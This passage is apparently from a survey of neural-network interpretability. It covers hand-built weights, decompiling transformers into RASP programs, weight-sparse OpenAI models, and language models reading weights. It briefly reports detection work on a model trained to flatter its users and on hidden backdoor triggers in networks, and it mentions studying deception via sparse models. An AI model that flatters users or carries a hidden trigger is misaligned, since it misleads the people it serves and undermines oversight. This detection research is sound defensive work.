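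The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of "understand". A programmer understands a sorting routine without being able to say how rounding errors affect it on one input in a million. However, the rare, disastrous failures that ARC hopes to anticipate could come from the details that a good summary omits. An algorithm that produced excellent estimates by a method nobody could follow would also meet ARC's standard, and ARC acknowledges that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. In the wider dispute over ambitious interpretability, ARC's approach is closer to formal verification than to turning weights into readable code.

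### Writing the weights by hand

Another test of understanding is to build a network without training it. ARC's hand-made versions are more accurate than the trained ones, although the largest also has more neurons. In early 2026, people competed to build the smallest transformer that could add ten-digit numbers. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* began with a guess that 100 weights would be enough. By the end of February, the smallest hand-made network had 36 weights and the smallest trained one had 311, though the 36-weight network works only with very precise arithmetic.

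AI models can now write weights too. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network, and it correctly concluded that the network had learned to play the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. It raised a small language model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights.

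Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could do all of this. The inputs of the game network had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so a simple map of its first-layer weights shows where the player moves. Labels helped a great deal here, as they did with the leap-year neuron. The language model had been getting stuck in loops during long answers, rather than being bad at maths as such.

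Unlike games and addition, a list of arbitrary facts has no short rules. In 2026, two interpretability researchers challenged people to write the weights of a small network that stores such a list. Each fact links a random pair of tokens to a random label, so the network can only memorise. Contestants may use formulas and step-by-step procedures but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. The organisers argue that anyone who understands how networks store facts should be able to write the weights without training.

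In their own attempt, each label has a set of neurons that stay at zero whenever that label is correct. Suppose Anna Jones and Ben Smith play golf, while Anna Smith and Ben Jones play tennis. A single neuron can't separate the two sports. To stay at zero for both golfers, its weights for the four names must add up to zero or less, but to be active for both tennis players, the same four weights must add up to more than zero. Two neurons can do it. Neuron G1 has weights of 1 for Anna and Smith and −1 for Ben and Jones, and G2 has the opposite weights. The score for golf is minus their sum:

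| Person | G1 | G2 | Score for golf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Jones (golf) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben Smith (golf) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna Smith (tennis) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben Jones (tennis) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Two more neurons do the same for tennis, and the output is the label with the higher score. In the real construction, labels share neurons to save space, which causes mistakes when all of a wrong label's neurons also happen to be at zero.

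If 90% of the answers have to be correct, trained networks store about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-made networks of the same size. This ratio stays nearly constant as the networks grow. If every answer has to be correct, the ratio reaches about 27 and keeps increasing. Choosing the input weights by hand and training only the output weights reduces the ratio to about 3.5 for both accuracy requirements.

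Other constructions do better. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, had already built fact-storing networks by a different method. When the organisers adapted it to their task, early results beat both of their own versions but fell well short of trained networks. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give an even simpler formula. Their network compares a question with every stored key and adds up the stored answers, each multiplied by the similarity of its key. If "France" has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.1 to "Germany", the result is Paris plus a tenth of Berlin, which is closest to Paris. On its own, this network comes within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones. A more elaborate version comes within a factor of 3 inside a transformer. It also restores some of the programmer's ability to edit, because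 each fact is a separate term in the sum that creates the output weights, so subtracting that term removes the fact.

One of the organisers later reported that AI agents had found hand-made solutions that store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more, though the organiser was still checking them. But equal capacity doesn't show that trained networks use the same method. In the organisers' first construction, inactive neurons identify a label, whereas trained networks seem to use active ones. The agents are now looking for weights that also resemble the trained ones.

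## Sorting, copying and counting: turning transformers into programs

A programmer can write a few lines in a language called RASP, and a compiler called Tracr will turn them into transformer weights that compute the same function. Going from weights back to a program is much harder, but in 2026 researchers recovered short programs from small transformers that had learned to sort, copy and count through ordinary training.

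### A language with a transformer's limits

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). An ordinary program can repeat a step as often as it needs to. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all positions in the text at once, so RASP is built around operations that a layer can carry out:

- `select` decides, for every position, which positions to take information from. In a transformer, an attention head does this.
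- `aggregate` averages the information from the selected positions, as a head does when it mixes their contents.
- An element-wise operation applies one function to each position separately, as a block of neurons does.

For example, a program can find the most frequent letter in "babc" by selecting every position and aggregating the letters. The result is 50% b, 25% a and 25% c, and the program returns the letter with the largest share.

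Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformers. Unlike a trained network, a compiled one has source code, so researchers can check an interpretability method against a known answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses hand-coded RASP transformers in this way. Its six programs decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the right order, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then made 100 variants of each network.

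All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so it is hard to tell from their answers which program each one runs. It is easier to tell from their internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity in this activity averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

Several groups have also recovered RASP programs from networks that Tracr compiled. This is easier than decompiling a trained network, because a compiled network's parts correspond to the lines of a program.

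### Rewriting a trained network exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) work with normally trained transformers of one to four layers. They first rewrite the whole network in D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP. The original RASP's `select` either picks a position or leaves it out, while D-RASP's version gives each position a score and uses the softmax formula to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, as a real attention head does.

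At the start, the residual stream at each position is a sum of two parts, one for the token and one for its position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying a version of one sum by a version of the other:

`(token + position) × (token + position)`

Multiplying this out gives four products, and each becomes a `select` line with its own table of numbers. The table for token × token has a row and a column for every token. An entry might show how much weight the head gives to a 10 when the current token is a 9. These lines use tokens and positions as variables in place of the numbers in the residual stream (up to 256), which mean little individually. The variables therefore have known meanings from the start, which is what Olah thought a reader of weights would need.

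Layer normalisation complicates this. Before each attention step and each block of neurons, a transformer subtracts the average from its list of numbers and divides by their spread. The lists (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). The divisor depends on the whole list, so nobody can work out the token's contribution without knowing the position's.

Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor. With a constant of 5, the two lists would become (−0.2, 0.2) and (−2, 2), and a network that relied on their being the same after division would no longer work. The researchers tune the constants to keep the network's output as close as possible to the original. They also cite evidence that trained language models can do without the varying divisor after some extra training, with little loss of performance.

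If the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program provably computes the same function as the network, but it can be extremely long. A network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616. The program starts with two variables, token and position. In each layer, every head makes a new version of each existing variable, and the neurons then double the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, and comparing every pair in each of its four heads takes 16 million lines. By the same arithmetic, a model with 36 layers of 32 heads, like the 7B language model, would need around 10¹²⁹ lines.

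### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines have no effect on the answer. To find the ones that do, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network, which either lets the real signal through or replaces it with a constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original. It starts with whole heads and blocks of neurons before moving on to individual lines, so the computer never has to write out all 16 million.

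The researchers then try to replace what remains with named operations from a library. For example, a table with large numbers only where the two tokens are the same becomes `k==q`. A function computed by neurons might become "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, they simplify the table's numbers or chart what the neurons do with sample inputs, and a person has to interpret the result.

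They count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position where the network was trained to answer, so the standard is stricter for longer answers. A program that differed from the network on one token in 1,000, at random, would match it on only about 90% of 100-token answers, while a program giving one-token answers could differ on one in ten and still pass. The program is compared with the network's predictions, so it also has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

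For the most frequent letter, the programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines both shrank to three:

`a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`

`logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))`

`prediction = softmax(logits1)`

The empty selector `s=[]` gives every position equal weight, so `a1` holds each letter's share of the text. `project` converts these shares into scores for the next token, where each letter's share contributes to that letter's score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

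Most programs are less tidy. Named operations replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the neuron functions. The average match stayed at 95% after these replacements, but the match fell to 80% and 86% for two of the published programs, below the researchers' threshold.

### Copying a list, line by line

One network learned to copy a list in which no token appears twice. Apart from some special rules for the markers, its program amounts to this:

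1. `s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))`
2. `a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)`
3. `s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))`
4. `a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)`
5. `logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))`
6. `logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))`
7. `prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2)`

Here q is the position collecting information, and k is a position it might collect from. Suppose the input is BOS 14 23 6 SEP, where BOS marks the beginning and SEP separates the list from the copy. The network should continue with 14 23 6 and then EOS, which marks the end.

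Line 1 selects the position just before the current one, and line 2 fetches the token there. Every token now carries a note of its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP |
| Previous token (a1) | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 |

Line 3 looks for a position whose note equals the current token, and line 4 fetches the token at that position. Line 5 makes that token the prediction. Line 6 adds a constant preference for EOS, which matters only if line 5 doesn't favour any number.

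| Current token | What line 3 finds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | The first token in the list, by a special rule | 14 |
| 14 | Position 3, whose note is 14 | 23 |
| 23 | Position 4, whose note is 23 | 6 |
| 6 | No number with the note 6 | EOS |

These steps form an induction head, the mechanism Olah described in language models. Theorists had already proposed that transformers copy such lists this way, and the decompiler recovered the program from the weights automatically.

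The program also shows when copying will fail. In the list 14 23 14 6, both 23 and 6 have the note 14, so line 4 returns an equal mixture of the two. Networks that copied lists with repeated tokens, but no repeated pairs of neighbours, had to match on pairs instead. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs for this task. One used neurons to combine each token with the two before it, and the other used only `select` and `aggregate`.

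### Sorting and matching brackets

The sorting program has five lines. Its `select` table isn't in the library, but a heat map makes it fairly clear. For any number, the table gives the most weight to slightly larger numbers. If the list is 10 15 4 9 and the network has just written 9, most of the weight goes to 10 and less to 15. The neurons then keep only the largest entry, so the next output is 10. After 15, no larger number remains, so the weight spreads over the whole list, which makes the neurons produce EOS. The network sorts by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote, which works because no number occurs twice.

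Another program, with four lines, checks brackets nested up to four deep. At each step it has to list every symbol that could come next. `aggregate` produces shares rather than counts, but BOS appears exactly once, so its share shows how long the text is. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for BOS, 2/4 for "(" and 1/4 for ")". The neurons roughly apply these rules:

- Another "(" is allowed if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the share of BOS. Here 1/4 is less than 1, so it is.
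- A ")" is allowed if there are more "(" than ")", which is also true.
- The text may end only if the two shares are equal, which they aren't yet.

### Which networks the method could decompile

The networks trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues then tested them on inputs of up to 150 because of an earlier conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also do the task on longer ones (length generalisation). If the conjecture is right because such networks learn the short program, a decompiler should be able to find that program.

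For each of eleven algorithmic tasks, the researchers kept the network that generalised best, and for some tasks they kept others as well:

| Task | Example | Generalised | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common bit | 0 1 1 → 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 → 1 0 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Most frequent letter | b a b c → b | Yes | Yes |
| Sort | 14 23 6 9 → 6 9 14 23 | Yes | Yes |
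| Count from one number to another | 14 19 → 14 15 16 17 18 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 14 23 6 → 14 23 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 14 23 6 → 6 23 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 3 5 3 8 → 3 5 3 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Copy any string of two symbols | a b a a → a b a a | No | No |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 1 0 0 1 0 → 0 | No | No |
| Add binary numbers | 11 + 1 → 100 | No | No |

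The researchers also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as the bracket language above. Fourteen of these networks generalised, and the method decompiled nine of them. It failed on all three that didn't generalise.

### Do networks that generalise contain short programs?

The pattern holds for every algorithmic task, but the choice of tasks helped. Most came from earlier studies of length generalisation, which had already proposed RASP programs for some of them. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody knows a short program. The failures are also hard to compare with the successes, because the networks that failed had not fully learned their tasks. On inputs of the length it had trained on, the network for binary addition was right only half the time, and the one for odd and even was right 94% of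 the time.

The researchers also trained ten networks for each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random seed. All ten networks trained to copy lists without repeated pairs generalised, but the method could decompile only seven. It also decompiled some networks that didn't generalise, including two for the interleaved strings and at least one for backwards copying.

A further test shows why a failed decompilation doesn't prove that a network has no short program. Six networks were almost perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones. A program for such a network normally has to reproduce its errors on long inputs too, and those errors may follow no simple rule. When the researchers required a match only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match stayed near zero.

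For the formal languages, the method failed on five networks that generalised, each time because of the layer-norm assumption. One was the network for brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules above gives a short program for this language. The network may use that program in a form the method can't handle, or it may do something else.

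Layer normalisation doesn't fully explain the failures, though. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections when layer normalisation was left unchanged and only connections were pruned.

The most interesting failure concerns the language of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that a version of RASP based on counting can't express this language, yet the network got every test string right, at all lengths. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy, which would mean the network hadn't really generalised. Otherwise, the result is a counterexample to the prediction.

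The evidence suggests that when a small transformer generalises on a task that has a short RASP program, it has often learned such a program. Finding a short program in a network is much weaker evidence that the network generalises, since networks that fail on long inputs can also contain one. Even when an extracted program matches the network, it may not be the only good description. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

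Huang and colleagues don't expect a whole language model to have a simple RASP program, because its training text is too varied. They think such a model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads found in real language models support this. Nobody has yet used their method to look for other such programs.

Michaud and colleagues (2024) had earlier turned small recurrent networks into Python programs in *Opening the AI Black Box*. Like the networks in AlgZoo, these read one item at a time, so a programmer would naturally write their computation as a loop. Python is also easier to read than a D-RASP program whose main step is a heat map.

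### Asking a language model to read the weights

Another approach is to give a language model the weights as text and ask it what they do. An answer in English is harder to check than a D-RASP program, which researchers can run and compare with the network on thousands of inputs.

The experiments by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra recognised a network that played Breakout, are the best-known example. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that they used several methods. GPT-6 Astra read raw weights without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. It used Python in every experiment on a language model, and in the one that improved a model's maths score, it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. With only Python and the weights of two language models, it couldn't tell which one had been trained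 to flatter its users, but it succeeded when it could also see their attention patterns.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested how much such answers depend on familiarity. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, image networks with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools or class names. Claude did well with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It worked out from the last layer's weights that the outputs fell into two groups, which corresponded to vehicles and animals.

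Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. For example, it mistook cars and trucks for deer and horses. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy for one that classified animal photographs, and decided that the output for trees meant "frog". Claude had found real structure in the numbers but labeled it from memory, which is the danger Wentworth saw in causal diagrams.

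Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and he didn't test GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader.

Training a model specifically to read weights works better, at least for tiny networks. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict the outputs of transformers with about 2,000. When the model had to compute a whole block of neurons at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%, exactly what it could achieve by ignoring the neurons' weights. When it instead did one multiplication by a grid of weights at a time and ordinary code handled the remaining steps, accuracy rose to 99% on networks it had never seen, though carrying out a network's calculations doesn't explain them.

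Kabra and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether some of its neurons were inactive. They then used its answers to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a network's output. The model's training included no networks with backdoors, but it detected 94% of backdoors of a standard type and wrongly flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had such a backdoor, the model would raise about 20 false alarms for every backdoor it caught.

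## Sparse language models: the cost of training for readability

Huang and colleagues decompiled networks that had been trained in the ordinary way, which does nothing to keep weights readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which nearly all weights had to be zero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which a person could hope to follow one by one. The method produced very clear circuits for some simple tasks, but it needs so much computing that the researchers don't expect anyone to train leading models with it.

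### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. They learned to predict the next token of Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote as training data.

Ordinary training leaves almost every weight at some number other than zero. Gao and colleagues added one step. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in every grid, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a grid could keep only two of its eight weights, then

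`0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7, 0.2, 0.3, −0.4, 0.1`

would become

`0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0`

Training starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the share in use, usually over the first half of the run, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A weight at zero can return if its next update makes it larger than one of the weights still in use. A milder rule keeps only about a quarter of the activity values at each point in the network.

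Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so the limit should discourage superposition.

### Isolating a circuit

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. Five of them are:

| What the model has to track | Choice |
|---|---|
| Which kind of quote opened a string | `')` or `")` |
| Whether a list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
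| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether a loop is a "for" or a "while" loop | `in` or `:` |
| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `r` or `w` |

For each task, they removed as many nodes from the network as they could to find the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has an on/off switch, much like the gates that Huang and colleagues put on connections. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training data.

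The size of a circuit is its number of edges, meaning the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Gao and colleagues average the sizes over tasks with the geometric mean, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is √(10 × 1,000) = 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

### Closing a quotation

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One sparse model handles this with 12 nodes and 9 edges. For text such as `print("hello`, the circuit works in two steps:

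1. Two neurons in an early layer process each token. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of opening quote. The "quote type" neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the last token. A positive result favours a double quote as the next token, and a negative result favours a single one.

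Suppose the detector gives the opening quote a score of 5 and ten other tokens a score of 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the quote receives 148 / (148 + 10), or 94% of the attention. The head then outputs 0.94 if the quote's type is +1 and −0.94 if it is −1.

A programmer would write much the same program, one that finds the opening quote and returns the same kind. When the researchers fixed every node outside the circuit at its average, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which play no part in this task. One node in the circuit keeps its meaning throughout the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as an especially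 clear example, and other nodes are messier.

### Counting brackets by averaging

A nested list may need two closing brackets where a flat list needs one. A second circuit chooses between them in three steps:

1. Opening brackets activate a detector.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so its output is the detector's average value.
3. Another head compares this average with a fixed threshold. Above the threshold, the model outputs `]]`, and below it, `]`.

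The weakness is that an average also depends on the length of the text. With invented numbers, let the detector be 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and let the threshold be 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
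| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the unpruned model. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may be averaging too, although a different mechanism could also fail on long inputs. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids this problem because it accounts for the length of the text.

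Predicting an error that nobody had seen is strong evidence that the explanation is right, but this circuit is less tidy than the one for quotations. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other parts that have 1,217 more edges. They also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They analysed in less detail a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the researchers had picked them because they looked simple.

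### The price in computing

On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because a larger network has more possible connections to choose from. Picking one connection out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the positions of the nonzero weights hold part of what the network has learned.

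Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is in large part because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on anything else.

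Gao and colleagues see considerable room to improve efficiency, since they prioritized quick experiments over efficient code. Still, they argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both limits. Gao and colleagues' more modest goal is a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which might show people what mechanisms to look for in stronger models.

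### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit that can do a task isn't necessarily the one the network uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task. The right answer after a phrase such as "when Rita went home," was "when" instead of "she", and for men's names it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The stories can't have taught the model this rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

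Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so the right pronoun could be found either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, one full model still got the pronoun right 81% of the time, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Many circuits pruned from it were almost always wrong on these sentences, as they would be if they followed the second rule.

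Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Part of the problem may be that Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests of faithfulness. The bracket circuit has stronger support than most, because the errors it predicted occurred in the unpruned model.

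### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did without tasks. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to predict those places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the function was

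`return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']`

It returns True at the two words that begin a Python import statement.

To test a function, the researchers restore the weight only where the function returns True. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it in the predicted places lowers the error to 2.001, the function accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. Restoring the weight only in all the other places should then achieve very little. A function passes if the predicted places account for at least 75% of the effect and the others for at most 25%. It may return True at no more than half of all positions, since a function that always returned True would otherwise do well. In the strictest count, functions also had to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text:

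| Model | Nonzero weights explained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Some explanations add detail that a description of the whole neuron would miss. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

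Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no explanation that passed. The true figure may be lower, because the functions could express little beyond a few neighbouring tokens and could hardly capture, for example, whether a word refers to a person. The rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, though the ranking of the four models being explained stayed the same.

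Even a perfect function shows only where a weight matters, not what the weight does there. The labels on the leap-year neuron's inputs have the same limitation.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models would be far more useful if they could explain the dense models that people already use. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests this as one way around the drawback of training for readability. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt with "bridges", which translate between the internal activity of a dense model and that of a sparse one.

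A bridge comes before every attention step and every block of neurons. One half converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's format, and the other converts it back. The sparse model and the bridges train together, partly on runs that begin in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other. Training pushes the predictions from these runs towards the dense model's own, so the sparse model has to match the dense one layer by layer as well as in its final answers.

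To test the bridges, the researchers gave a small dense model a string that opened with a double quote. In the sparse model, they set the quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, translated this change through a bridge, and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which normally end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon to a different line, but the effect was weaker.

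Two hand-picked edits to a four-layer model are only preliminary evidence that bridges work. If bridges also work for larger models, researchers could save computing by training a sparse counterpart for just one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, don't train a separate sparse model. They approximate each grid of dense weights W as the product of two sparse grids:

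`W ≈ A × B`

This places a row of new units between the inputs and the outputs. A lists the few inputs that each unit reads, and B lists the few outputs it writes to. For example, a 10-by-10 grid in which every weight is 0.5 has 100 connections. A single unit that adds up the ten inputs and sends half the sum to each output produces the same outputs with 20 connections. Real grids don't split exactly into so few connections, so the method searches for a sparse pair whose outputs on sample text are close to the original's.

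The researchers replaced all 48 weight matrices in the attention and neuron blocks of GPT-2 Small. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, so the researchers retrained the nonzero weights without adding connections. This lowered the model's prediction error from 3.90 to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model they trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights. Decomposition and retraining used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training the other model used 2.9 billion. Circuits from the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuit impaired the decomposed model but had little or no effect on the model trained to be sparse.

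However, about a third of the weights remain in both models, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest. In the largest model they studied, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one grid. They also warn against assuming that every unit has a single meaning. Of the six units they examined in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and two responded to grammar or names.

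### Does readability have to cost capability?

Critics of this research argue that ordinary training works well because the network can develop whatever internal concepts best predict the data. In their view, a strict readability constraint blocks useful concepts and makes the network worse, while a weak one leaves it almost as hard to read as before. A strict constraint would do no harm if it matched the concepts the network needed, but its designers would have to know those concepts already.

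The OpenAI experiment supports the first half of this argument, since sparser models of the same size predicted code less well, but it counts against the second half. The researchers did not specify a quote detector or a distinction between the two kinds of quote. They guessed only that concepts should have few connections, and recognisable concepts appeared. The guess was incomplete, because in harder tasks concepts were still spread over several nodes. Some of the sparse models' inefficiency also comes from the design of today's chips, which has nothing to do with whether the concepts are right.

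Other constraints have increased prediction error much less. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took trained models and penalised attention between tokens while keeping prediction error close to its original level. OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, kept only 0.44% of its attention connections, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. This makes it much easier to see which tokens a model combines, but the weights remain dense, so the neurons are no easier to read.

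In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) constrained the neurons instead. In each layer of a small model trained on children's stories, only 8 of 8,192 neurons can be active at a time. A language model given a short description of a neuron was right 87% of the time about which passages activated it. For a dense model with the same prediction error, the figure was 61%, where guessing would score 50%. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense one, so readability again required extra resources, though the increase was far below a hundredfold.

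The timing of a constraint may matter as much as its strictness. Draye and colleagues and Yan and colleagues started with functions that ordinary training had already found, and only had to rewrite them in a simpler form. OpenAI's sparse models had to learn the function while training removed most of their connections, which is probably much harder.

The company Guide Labs argues that making a model readable need not make it less capable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), it reports that training models for readability and text prediction together worked over a thousandfold range of computing, and that larger models separated human concepts more clearly. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), one of its models also formed thousands of concepts that nobody had explicitly trained it to learn, including British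 spelling and a shared concept for "you" in six languages. This suggests that designers don't have to know every concept in advance. But a list of concepts doesn't explain how a model combines them. Gao and colleagues could trace that weight by weight in the quotation circuit.

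## Large language models: replacing parts with readable code

Researchers can also start from an existing model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. They write readable code that imitates one of the model's parts, then replace that part with the code. If the model works nearly as well as before, and clearly better than with the part deleted, the code has probably captured what that part contributed.

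### Python programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried using programs to replace only the step in which an attention head calculates how much attention each token gives to the others. Each program takes a sentence and returns a table in which each row shows how one token divides its attention. What the head copies still depends on learned weights.

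Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs:

1. The researchers ran the target model on simple children's stories and recorded where each head attended.
2. They gave Claude a summary of a head's strongest attention weights and asked for a Python function that would predict the head's attention in new sentences.
3. They scored the function, showed Claude its best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision.
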